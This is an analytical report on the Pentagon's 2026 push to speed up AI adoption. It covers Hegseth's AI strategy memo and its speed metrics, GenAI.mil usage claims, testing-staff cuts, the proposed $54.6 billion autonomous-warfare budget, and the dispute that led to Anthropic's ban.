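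The prospect of a private-sector job can also make officials stricter. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, and the 284 accounting cases they worked on. Lawyers who later joined private firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively. One explanation is that law firms want to hire people who have proved their skill, so winning cases is the best way for these lawyers to get a good job.

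*The Value of the Revolving Door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2014) measured how companies' share prices moved when presidents from six administrations announced Senate-confirmed Pentagon appointees with ties to those companies. Companies gained value when one of their people received a Pentagon post, and also when they hired a former official. Close competitors showed no such gain, so industry-wide news probably wasn't the cause. Investors evidently expected these companies to benefit, but the price changes don't show whether investors expected favors or just better knowledge of what the Pentagon wanted.

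Nobody appears to have applied a comparable design to officials' positions on AI. There are few senior officials, their decisions differ greatly, and many of the relevant records are secret. The patent study gives reason to suspect that the prospect of a job affects some purchases, but it is much weaker evidence that it affects opposition to a pause. An examiner can do a favor for one company, whereas a general who speaks against a pause helps the whole industry and can expect less gratitude from any single employer. The study of financial lawyers suggests that the effect depends heavily on what employers reward. A company that wants a former official who can get software to troops quickly will reward support for adoption, but it may not care about that person's views on limiting the next generation of models.

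## The Pentagon's 2026 AI Acceleration Strategy and what it rewards officials for

The Pentagon has put some of its internal rewards for officials in writing. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent commanders and senior officials a six-page memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He told them to build an "AI-first" military and explained how he would measure their progress. Two related memos came out the same day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

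Hegseth's strategy is for the military to adopt the private laboratories' newest models sooner. He did not discuss whether anyone should limit what the laboratories build next.

### The seven projects

Hegseth chose seven "Pace-Setting Projects" to show the rest of the department how fast he expected it to work.

| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Combat | Elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with and against AI |
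| Agent Network | Combat | AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) help plan campaigns and manage battles, including strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Combat | Faster simulations, to stay ahead of enemies that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in "hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replace "static" deterrence with "dynamic pressure", which Hegseth did not explain further |
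| GenAI.mil | Office work | Put commercial AI models in front of all three million personnel |
| Enterprise Agents | Office work | Work out how to build and deploy agents for administrative tasks |

One person leads each project and answers for its results. The leaders report monthly to the deputy secretary and to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. They had six months to produce a first version that its intended users could demonstrate. Every service, combatant command and defense agency also had 30 days to name at least three more projects, which the CDAO would track and rank "by speed and impact."

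### What early fielding earns and what delay costs

Hegseth told the CDAO to measure how quickly the projects deploy AI, how much people use it, and how it affects missions. He wrote that future funding decisions would "principally be made on the basis of these metrics." An official who fields a system early and attracts many users can therefore report good monthly numbers and make a stronger case for funding the next year. Hegseth also called for new models to reach the troops within 30 days of public release, and he made a supplier's ability to meet that deadline a primary criterion for buying models.

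An official who wants more time for testing is in a weaker position. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with contracting and hiring rules. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law. An office that refuses to share data with the CDAO must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Three days after signing the memo, Hegseth gave the CDAO 30 days to define its measures of speed, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

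The effect on an official can be put in the same terms as the earlier calculation about blame. Suppose a new system has a serious flaw with probability p, and another month of testing would find it. The official loses F by fielding a flawed system and D by delaying a sound one. Testing for another month is the better choice for the official when

p > D / (D + F).

Suppose an official counts delaying a sound system as a loss of 1 and fielding a flawed one as a loss of 9. The official keeps testing if the chance of a flaw is above 10 percent. If the monthly reviews raise the loss from delay to 6, that threshold rises to 40 percent, even though the system is no safer and a failure in the field would do just as much harm.

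This problem is worse because a delay shows up in the next monthly report, while a flaw may not appear until a war. Military officers usually change jobs every two or three years, so the person who skipped a test may have left the job by then.

The memo does not give managers complete freedom. The board cannot waive laws, and *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a guide for program managers by Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, sets Hegseth's demands alongside binding requirements in the fiscal 2026 defense policy act. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that the Pentagon measures success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability or performance. That overlooks the measure of mission effects. But mission effects are harder to count than users and days, so the user and day counts will probably matter more in a monthly meeting.

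### "Imperfect alignment"

Inkstick also criticizes Hegseth's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a model does what people intend, but in government it often means agreement among offices. Hegseth used the word in a paragraph about deployment speed and didn't define it. He may have been accepting that troops would use models that might not work as intended, or objecting to the delays involved in getting offices to agree.

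There is a reasonable case for fielding AI quickly, as Hegseth wants. A soldier can die for lack of a tool that is still being tested, and some faults appear only in real use. But Hegseth did not estimate the risk of delay or the risk of fielding flawed systems. He also applied the same rule to every kind of system, even though a mistake in targeting software can kill people and a chatbot that drafts award citations badly is only a nuisance.

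The memo is also weak evidence that strategic judgment about China was behind the policy. Hegseth called military AI a "race" and an "arms race" but never named China. He wrote that the United States already led its adversaries in bringing AI into its forces and had to build on that lead. He may have had evidence that the lead was shrinking, perhaps in the classified annex, but the public text contains none. The memo opens by quoting President Trump's executive order on AI dominance, which suggests political direction more than a judgment about China.

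### What changed between administrations

President Biden had also told the agencies to hurry in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which he signed in October 2024. He warned that the country could lose ground to "strategic competitors" unless the government acted with "responsible speed," and asked agencies to buy AI faster, hire more specialists, and plan for larger computing facilities.

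Biden attached more conditions than Hegseth did. Each agency needed a chief AI officer and a governance board. A separate framework would list forbidden uses and set minimum safeguards for "high-impact" ones, including tests, human oversight and continued monitoring. Agencies could waive some safeguards when a mission required it, but they had to list their high-impact uses every year and protect whistleblowers. Biden also made the AI Safety Institute, a civilian body, the main contact for voluntary tests of frontier models before release. The tests could have revealed dangers, but they did not give the institute power to stop a release.

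The Pentagon was pushing for AI adoption before either memo. Its first AI strategy, written in 2018 during Trump's first term, warned about Chinese and Russian investment and the risks of falling behind. The 2023 strategy, under Biden, again called for faster adoption and treated responsible use as part of the goal. The officials who received Hegseth's orders were therefore already familiar with both aims.

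On June 5, 2026, Trump revoked Biden's memo. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to make frontier models available "without delay" but also to test them and keep them controllable. It keeps commanders accountable for how their people use AI and calls for standard testing methods and a test range. It omits Biden's requirement for governance boards and his call for a list of forbidden uses, and it leaves the detailed rules to a new policy due within 90 days. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says Biden's memo had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates."

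Observers read the June memo in very different ways:

- Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon under Biden, found "more continuity than change." He made the case in Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, where he also doubted that the White House would carry out its promises of accountability.
- Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from cautious governance to speed.
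- EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to rights.
- Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a turn toward caution.

The sources disagree partly because they compare the June memo with different policies. Klare compares it with Trump's earlier hands-off approach, while EPIC and Small Wars Journal compare it with Biden's policies.

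The push for AI adoption survived two changes of party in the White House, so political direction does not explain it well. Political direction explains the change in safeguards much better, because they became weaker after the president changed, and neither Hegseth nor Trump cited new evidence that AI had become safer.

### GenAI.mil: from 80,000 users to 2 million

GenAI.mil is the project that most employees have seen. It launched on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini. DefenseScoop reported that employees saw a pop-up that read "I want YOU to use AI," and that people in one senior Army official's office wondered whether their computers had been hacked. Use was "highly encouraged," according to a poster in the Pentagon. Within two months, every service except the Coast Guard had made GenAI.mil its main platform for generative AI.

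| Date | Claimed figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | About 80,000 | People in the department using generative AI |
| February 2026 | 1.1 million | Unique users since the launch |
| May 2026 | 1.3 million | Users, who had sent more than 57 million prompts |
| June 12, 2026 | 1.5 million | People "using AI every day" |
| June 30, 2026 | 1.7 million | Users |
| September 22, 2026 | 1.7 million | People who have ever used it, about 500,000 of them almost daily |
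| September 23, 2026 | Up to 2 million | Users in a week |

The February figure comes from DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*, and the May figures come from CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reported Michael's June 12 claim, and the later June figure comes from Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). The September figures come from Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026) and from MeriTalk.

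Two of these claims are hard to reconcile with the others. Users sent an average of about 350,000 prompts a day between the launch and late May. If 1.5 million people were using the platform every day in June, they would have sent at least 1.5 million prompts a day, more than four times that average. Use was growing, but in September James Mazol, Michael's deputy, counted only half a million near-daily users. Michael probably described the total number of users as daily users.

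The last figure is also odd because more people apparently used the platform in one week than had ever used it as of the day before. Mazol may have been repeating an old number, since Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, had already given 1.7 million at the end of June. The Pentagon also added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August, which could have brought in new users. Stanley gave the 2 million figure while arguing against a slowdown in AI development, so he had reason to prefer a large number. Graham (2026) reported the same claim in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

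Even an accurate count would not show how valuable the platform is. By May, users had averaged about 44 prompts each since the launch, or roughly two a week. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that people use it for memos, slides and award packages, and that some service members doubt it does much for combat. Officials have also boasted of using it to write reports to Congress (Hale 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). A faster report saves money only if it is still correct and checking it does not take up the time saved.

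The Department of Defense says that users have cut "many tasks from months to days", but it does not list the tasks or give error rates. The Pentagon could easily have arranged a better test by giving the platform to some offices a few months before others and comparing their work. Instead, it offered the platform to everyone on the same day, which left no comparison group.

The usage figures are still some evidence of value. People rarely return to a useless program almost every day, and half a million regular users is a lot even in a workforce of three million. But once usage helps decide funding, managers have a reason to encourage it whether or not it helps, which makes the figures a less reliable measure of value.

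### Fewer testers, more systems to test

In May 2025, before he ordered the acceleration, Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent testing office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, from about 94 people to 46. Congress had created the office in 1983 to get assessments of new weapons that were independent of the people buying them. Hegseth said some of its work was redundant. The services carry out most tests themselves, so testing continued, but the cut left fewer people to question the results.

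The CDAO also lost many senior leaders and specialists after Trump's second term began. The office had opened with a chief of AI assurance, whose job was to check that systems work as intended, and a chief technology officer. By July 2025 it had eliminated the technology officer's directorate, which had received more than $340 million for fiscal 2024, according to MeriTalk's *DoD CDAO to Cut CTO Directorate in FY2026 Budget*. An official said the cut would have "minimal mission impact" because the other directorates had their own technical staff.

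Trump's June order for standard testing methods therefore gave new work to a department that had recently lost testers. Hegseth may have expected the methods to make testing cheaper. A manager who sees the testing staff shrink while the monthly speed reviews continue will probably still conclude that speed matters more than testing.

### The CDAO's lower rank and new name

In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its main AI office, the CDAO, down a level in the hierarchy and put it under Michael, which one might not expect if AI were the Pentagon's favorite cause. The Pentagon had created the CDAO in late 2021 by merging several data and AI offices, and in June 2022 the office reported directly to the deputy secretary (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s AI, data office fully operational as leadership posts filled*). In MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*, a defense official said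 the 2025 move would create a "powerful innovation engine" and add no extra reviews.

The office kept its power despite its lower rank. Five months after the move, Hegseth let it direct the release of any Pentagon data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and asked it to rank other organizations' AI projects. Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gained the most. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms* reports that one of the related January memos also placed the Pentagon's innovation bodies under a single chief technology officer. Critics could call this empire-building, but a secretary who wanted faster results might also put one person in charge.

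On November 13, 2026, the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. Its existing programs would "continue uninterrupted," according to the release quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Trump had ordered the government in September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," and the Marine Corps said in October that the new term covered the same technologies and changed none of the rules.

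The renaming is an unusually clear case of political direction. Officials across the government changed their language within weeks of an order, and the new words described no new technology. Stanley said the name reflected a move "beyond experimental prototypes," although Maven had been in daily use for years. When officials adopt a president's vocabulary so readily, similar speeches from many agencies are weak evidence that each has studied the question for itself.

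### Why leaders had to order acceleration

Many of the Pentagon's older incentives discourage AI adoption. Promotion boards have traditionally favored officers who command units. An officer who spends several years building software may become valuable to a technology company but fall behind classmates who led troops. The AI commission recommended separate technical career fields in 2021, and in December 2025 the Army announced an officer specialty in AI and machine learning. The specialty could eventually become the kind of path to high rank that Stephen Rosen described. Hegseth's January memo covers special pay and faster hiring but not officer promotions.

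Certification is another obstacle. Before software can run on a military network, an official must grant an "authority to operate", which confirms that its security risks are acceptable. That official may take the blame for a leak but gets little credit for a useful program, and so has reason to be cautious. Fear of blame can lead officials to exaggerate foreign threats, but it can also make them slow to approve software that might help against those threats. Edwards reported that by mid-2026 the Pentagon was trying out AI agents to do some of the paperwork.

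There is little survey evidence on what officers think. Paul Lushenko, an Army officer and researcher, surveyed officers attending the Army and Naval war colleges for a 2023 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He found that officers could support the use of AI-enabled weapons without fully trusting them. They may have expected a rival to use such weapons anyway, or been accustomed to accepting equipment that others chose. His respondents were senior officers selected for further study, so they do not represent the whole force. The survey was also not about promotions or limits on frontier AI.

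Many Pentagon employees were evidently willing to use AI, but unclear rules and slow approvals had held them back. Michael said that earlier rules had been unclear and that "we just blew through that." A million people then tried GenAI.mil in two months, with encouragement but apparently without a general order to use it. Adopting a chatbot did not threaten anyone's command, but changing how the services fight could, and for that Hegseth relied on deadlines, budget reviews and named officials who would have to answer for delays.

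So leaders probably did need to order acceleration, at least in combat and certification. If ordinary officials' careers had already rewarded speed, Hegseth would not have needed a board to remove barriers. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) also describes White House impatience with the agencies' pace. The pressure came mainly from political appointees, several of them from the technology industry, which fits Posen's account of civilians pushing reluctant services to change. The appointees may have acted on a judgment about China, on the president's wishes, or on what they had learned in business, and the orders alone do not show which mattered most.

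Those orders changed officials' incentives. Praising rapid adoption in 2024 might have carried a small career risk, but an official who does so after January 2026 is repeating what the secretary rewards. The more recent praise is therefore weaker evidence of what the official believes.

The new rewards do not give officials much reason to oppose restraint, though. If the laboratories stopped releasing new models, the Pentagon could meet its 30-day deadline without effort. Stanley told the September 22 conference that putting AI into everything "scares me," because there was not enough computing power. He wanted models sized for each task, and a more powerful generation of models would not necessarily solve the shortage.

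## The autonomous-warfare budget, 2023 to 2026

Speed reviews and user counts matter to officials partly because they affect who gets money. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a small office that tests drones and had received $225.9 million the year before. This appeared to be the largest one-year increase for any defense program or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). If agencies support AI because it enlarges their budgets, there should be evidence of that motive in this request. By early December, Congress had approved none of the increase.

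### Replicator

The office grew out of the Replicator initiative, which Kathleen Hicks, Biden's deputy defense secretary, announced in August 2023. She said China's main advantage was mass, meaning more ships, missiles and people. She said the United States would answer with thousands of drones cheap enough to lose in battle, and she gave the Pentagon 18 to 24 months to field them.

The Pentagon published no total for Replicator deliveries when the deadline passed in August 2025, and press reports put them in the hundreds. *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, a commentary in Defense One, lists what went wrong. Some drones had technical faults or did not work with the military's command systems, and others cost too much or took too long to build. Many of the systems were unfinished or existed only as concepts. The Pentagon also failed to buy software that could direct a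 swarm of different drones. Replicator had no dedicated budget line, so officials kept moving money from other programs, and Congress grew impatient.

The Pentagon requested $500 million for Replicator in fiscal 2025, according to Task & Purpose. That was less than a thousandth of the defense budget. Officials who were citing China mainly to get more money would probably have asked for more, so Replicator's beginnings are fairly consistent with a strategic judgment about China.

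In late 2025 the Pentagon folded Replicator into DAWG, which it had placed under U.S. Special Operations Command. A few months later it requested more than 100 times as much money for DAWG as it had for Replicator. Officials may have honestly concluded that the first effort was too small and lacked a permanent home, but an agency that wants to grow could give the same explanation for almost any failure.

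### What the money was for

The table shows how the Pentagon divided the request. The amounts come from Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Buying drones and other unmanned systems | $16.9 billion |
| Defending against enemy drones | $14.4 billion |
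| Contested logistics (moving supplies under attack) | $13.5 billion |
| Collaborative autonomy (software that lets machines work together) | $4.5 billion |
| Personnel and institutional systems | $4.3 billion |
| DAWG's regular budget | $1.0 billion |

Officials described the plan in different ways. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney told reporters that most of the money was for rapid innovation and new capabilities. Another defense official, in a Bloomberg story republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026), said the vast majority of the Pentagon's whole $75 billion drone request, which included DAWG's share, would go to testing, buying or modifying drones already in use. Todd Harrison, a budget expert at the American Enterprise Institute, said he would first look for a better description of what DAWG would buy.

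The request was about 242 times DAWG's previous budget, but that ratio exaggerates the growth because DAWG would have up to five years to spend most of the money. Spread evenly, the request comes to about $11.7 billion a year, or 52 times the earlier figure. The earlier budget also covered only one small office, whereas the request covers a plan for drones across the whole military. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates and expands coordinated departmental oversight."

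The Pentagon has not said how much of the money would have gone to existing programs anyway, but a rough estimate is possible. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* lists $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems of every kind. Of that, $39.2 billion comes from the DAWG plan, excluding the plan's regular budget and counter-drone money. The remaining $14.8 billion is close to the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for autonomy across all the services for fiscal 2026.

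The services therefore seem to have kept their existing drone programs, and most of the $39.2 billion was probably new money. If the categories match reasonably well, the Pentagon asked to spend about four times as much on autonomous systems as the year before.

### Why most of it needed a separate bill

Only $1 billion of DAWG's money was in the regular defense budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by simple majority. Republicans had used one in 2025 to add about $150 billion for defense. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said the method gave the Pentagon more time to spend the money and suited one-time increases and fast-changing technology. The extra time mattered because, according to the Defense One commentary, DAWG did not have enough contracting officers, lawyers and managers to spend $54 billion in a year.

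An agency trying to maximize its budget would normally want the money in its regular budget, because Congress tends to start from last year's amount. Hegseth called the drone money a one-time investment, and 98 percent of it was in a bill that might never pass. That would be an odd choice for an agency seeking permanent growth.

It could also mean that drones were a lower priority than the ships and aircraft in the regular budget, although the Pentagon put $47 billion for munitions into the same bill and wanted those. Perhaps it expected Congress to fund popular programs even if the bill failed.

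The committees that write the annual spending bills objected. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee argued that weapons makers need steady orders before they will invest in factories. It added that the Pentagon had committed only half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. House appropriators called the funding strategy "risky and uncoordinated," according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

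These arguments are sensible, but the appropriators also had a stake. The armed services committees control defense money in a reconciliation bill, so the Pentagon's plan would have taken control of $350 billion away from the appropriators.

### What Congress did

| Date in 2026 | Action | Effect on DAWG |
|---|---|---|
| June | House Appropriations Committee approves its defense bill | $1 billion |
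| July | House allows a $60 billion reconciliation bill, mainly for the Iran war | No drone money specified |
| September | Stopgap law funds the government until December 11 | Spending frozen at the old level |
| November | Senate Appropriations Committee's Republicans release their bill | $3 billion extra |

A House Appropriations Committee bill summary gives the House amount, and *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold* (Hadley, 2026) describes the freeze. If the Senate's $3 billion is on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, DAWG would get about 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted. Even the House's $1 billion would be more than four times DAWG's previous budget.

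Neither bill had become law by early December. As of November 30, Congress had not finished any of its 12 annual spending bills, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. Democrats had won both chambers in the November elections and had little reason to settle before taking over in January. McDougall (2026) reported in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* that the expected new chair of the House Armed Services Committee was talking about a $1 trillion cap on defense spending.

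Trump insisted that his $1.5 trillion defense request "cannot be cut!" But the reconciliation bill appeared to have reached a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. The White House then prepared for another stopgap through March and asked Congress to exempt some programs from the freeze. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) describes exceptions that include more than $20 billion for submarines, $5 billion for missile defense and language to begin building a new battleship, but none for drones.

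The annual defense policy act, which authorizes programs but does not fund them, was also unfinished. The House had passed its version in July. The full Senate never voted on its committee's version, and negotiators from both chambers were still working on a compromise at the start of December.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The planned organization grew along with the budget request. In April, Hegseth wanted a sub-unified command, which is a headquarters inside an existing command. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to approve a bill that would create a full combatant command for autonomous systems (Breaking Defense, *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*, 2026). A four-star general would lead it (Novelly, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*, 2026).

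On September 30 Hegseth announced his own four-star Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that it would have "service-like authorities," letting it buy its own equipment as the Army and Navy do. Hegseth set a target date of October 1, 2027, and appointed a small team, Project Agincourt, to prepare for the command. The command needs legislation, which Congress had not passed by early December.

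It also needs start-up funds, which were to come from the reconciliation bill, according to Myers (2026) in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*. In October, Special Operations Command began folding DAWG into a new Task Force Autonomous Warfare, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*. Congress had not yet voted on the $54.6 billion request, which centered on DAWG.

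### China, Ukraine or a new office

In 2023 officials justified cheap drones mainly by the need to offset China's numbers. In 2026 they talked more about Ukraine and the Middle East. The new reason was a good one, although someone looking for threat inflation could say that the Pentagon wanted the money and changed the reason to suit the news. Iran had attacked energy facilities around the Persian Gulf with cheap drones. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS told Task & Purpose that $100,000 drones were destroying radars worth millions. Hegseth complained that the United States could not afford to shoot down cheap drones with $2 million missiles, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*.

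The way the money is divided also makes military sense. Iran's attacks are a reason to spend $14.4 billion on defense against drones. Money for moving supplies under attack would help most in the Pacific, where American forces would have to fight far from home. China was therefore probably still part of the reasoning, even though officials mentioned it less.

Battlefield lessons explain the budget's size and timing less well. Ukraine had shown the value of cheap drones by 2023, but the Pentagon's requests stayed modest for two more years. The Iran war began about five weeks before the White House published its budget, so it probably came too late to shape most of the request.

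Political direction better explains the jump. In January 2026 Trump called for a $1.5 trillion defense budget, and the final request was about $445 billion more than the year before. A department that has to find uses for that much extra money will make some very large requests, and drones were an obvious choice after four years of war in Ukraine.

Institutional incentives are easiest to see in the number of organizations competing to run autonomous warfare. Besides DAWG, the new task force and the planned command, U.S. Southern Command, which covers Latin America, set up its own autonomous warfare command. A spokesperson told Task & Purpose that DAWG's resources would help it with missions such as "countering narcoterrorism." Drug traffickers have little to do with the Chinese threat that justified Replicator, so Southern Command seems to have looked for a way to use a growing budget.

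But a sincere believer in drones would also want a separate organization, to give specialists the kind of path to high rank that Stephen Rosen described. Hegseth announced new job specialties for autonomous warfare along with the command.

Emil Michael said the Pentagon would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying drones if Congress refused the reconciliation money, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. Canceling a ship or an aircraft to pay for drones would be the best test of the Pentagon's motives and strong evidence of a strategic judgment, because it would anger the service that lost the weapon. By early December the Pentagon had not announced such a trade.

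### Who lobbied and who objected

It is hard to tell who lobbied for the drone money, because lobbying reports usually name a bill rather than a budget line. The companies that stood to gain were close to the Pentagon. Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the drone maker Anduril, was a guest at the speech in which Hegseth announced the command. Hegseth also named him a co-director of Project Meridian, a study of future warfare, together with Elon Musk and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. These ties do not show that Luckey or Musk asked for the $54.6 billion.

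Members of Congress had local reasons to be enthusiastic. At a hearing in March, one senator looked forward to drone designs from Oklahoma and California and parts from New Hampshire and Florida (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026, transcript). DAWG's director, Major General Marques, testified at the same hearing and, in a written statement published by the committee, called his group a "critical proof of concept." A month later, the Pentagon asked to multiply the group's budget. The committee's Republicans have since called the Pentagon's approach "fantastic" in a post reproduced by SOFX. But the committee's bill would also ban defense contractors from paying dividends and buying back their own shares, provisions the contractors are unlikely to have requested.

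No service chief appears to have publicly opposed the new command, even though it could take control of purchases away from the services. Their silence is weak evidence of their views, since serving officers rarely contradict the defense secretary in public.

The Army's actions were more mixed. In September it was about to end an airborne battalion's special drone mission, which drew on lessons from Ukraine, and return the unit to ordinary infantry work. Four senators (a Democrat, an independent and two Republicans) protested in a letter, DefenseScoop reported in *Lawmakers with ‘deep concerns’ press Army leadership*. The Army may have needed the infantry more, but the decision fits Barry Posen's account of cautious military organizations.

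### Drones and frontier AI

Most of this money has little to do with frontier AI. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, says that people still control most drones in Ukraine remotely. The DAWG plan's most AI-heavy category, collaborative autonomy, accounts for about 8 percent of the $53.6 billion. Even in that category, the software mostly has to steer and coordinate aircraft, so a pause at frontier AI labs would hardly affect the plan.

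In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, Scharre estimated that AI makes up roughly 1 percent of the defense budget. He therefore sees the United States and China as being in an "adoption competition" over AI rather than a spending "arms race." He expects the winner to be the military that learns to use the technology best.

The fiscal 2027 request would have raised that share to about 4 percent of the total, with $58.5 billion for AI and the networks that connect commanders, sensors and weapons. But $46 billion of this was for a "sovereign AI arsenal" of government-owned computing infrastructure, and that money also depended on reconciliation. Without the $46 billion, the remaining $12.5 billion would be about 1 percent of the regular defense budget, the same share as in Scharre's estimate.

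Private investors spend far more on AI than the Pentagon does. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in American AI at about $109 billion in 2024, not counting what large technology companies spent on their own data centers. The Pentagon's AI request for fiscal 2025 was $1.8 billion, about one-sixtieth as much. By Scharre's broader estimate, military AI spending would have been $8 billion or $9 billion, still only about one-thirteenth of private investment.

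A ban on autonomous weapons could threaten programs, promotions and perhaps a whole command. Budgets therefore give defense officials a direct reason to oppose limits on these weapons, but a much weaker reason to oppose a pause in frontier AI.

The $46 billion request for computing is the main exception. The Pentagon already had too little computing power to run existing models, and it could use government-owned data centers for that. But Congress would probably be less willing to pay for so many new data centers if the laboratories had agreed to stop building larger models. The request was pending for most of 2026, so Pentagon officials had at least one budgetary reason to want frontier AI to keep advancing.

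## The Anthropic ban and the NSA's use of Mythos

In January 2026 Hegseth told the military to field the newest commercial models within 30 days of release. Less than two months later he banned Anthropic, a leading maker of such models, because it would not drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon that spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive American networks, kept using an Anthropic model despite the ban.

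Hegseth's office and the NSA faced the same competition from China, so their disagreement helps to separate institutional incentives from strategic judgment. It is mainly evidence about adoption, because Anthropic's limits covered how the Pentagon used its models and would not have slowed the development of new ones. The government came closer to restraint in June, when it forced Anthropic to suspend a model that had just gone on sale.

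### Two conditions and "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers, according to an Anthropic court petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic held a $200 million contract and was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified networks.

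Emil Michael, who took charge of the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, thought Anthropic's terms were too restrictive. In September the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses." Officials told the New York Times that Anthropic had given them 25 pages of restrictions, which months of talks reduced to two. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Times account appears in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*.

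Michael described the talks on a podcast, according to an Associated Press story carried by WTOP. He said he had asked Anthropic to imagine a Chinese hypersonic missile that left the United States 90 seconds to respond, and Anthropic offered an exception for that case. He then raised drone swarms, and Anthropic offered another. Michael decided that exceptions would not work because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account.

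His case for general terms is reasonable, since a commander should not have to ask a supplier's permission during a war. But if his account is right, Anthropic had already conceded the case of the Chinese missile. The talks failed over whether a company could set any general limit on the military.

Anthropic argued that current AI systems were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, rejected the phrase "all lawful uses" because American law permits domestic surveillance, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. Hegseth answered that Raytheon does not tell the military how to use its missiles. The comparison is imperfect because the military can test a missile for its one purpose, while a general-purpose model can fail in ways that its maker may understand better than the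 buyer.

### The ban and the order to contractors

On February 27 Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude but gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which also let him bar contractors from using its products in their defense work.

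Other companies took Anthropic's place. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Michael. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* reports that by May the Pentagon had also signed agreements with Microsoft and Nvidia.

Removing Claude took longer than planned. In August, officials said close to 100 percent of the military systems that had used it on classified networks had switched to other models. But on September 10, after the 180-day deadline, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified AI workload had moved, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026). The officials may have been counting systems, and Michael the work those systems do. The officials and Michael both said Maven no longer used Claude.

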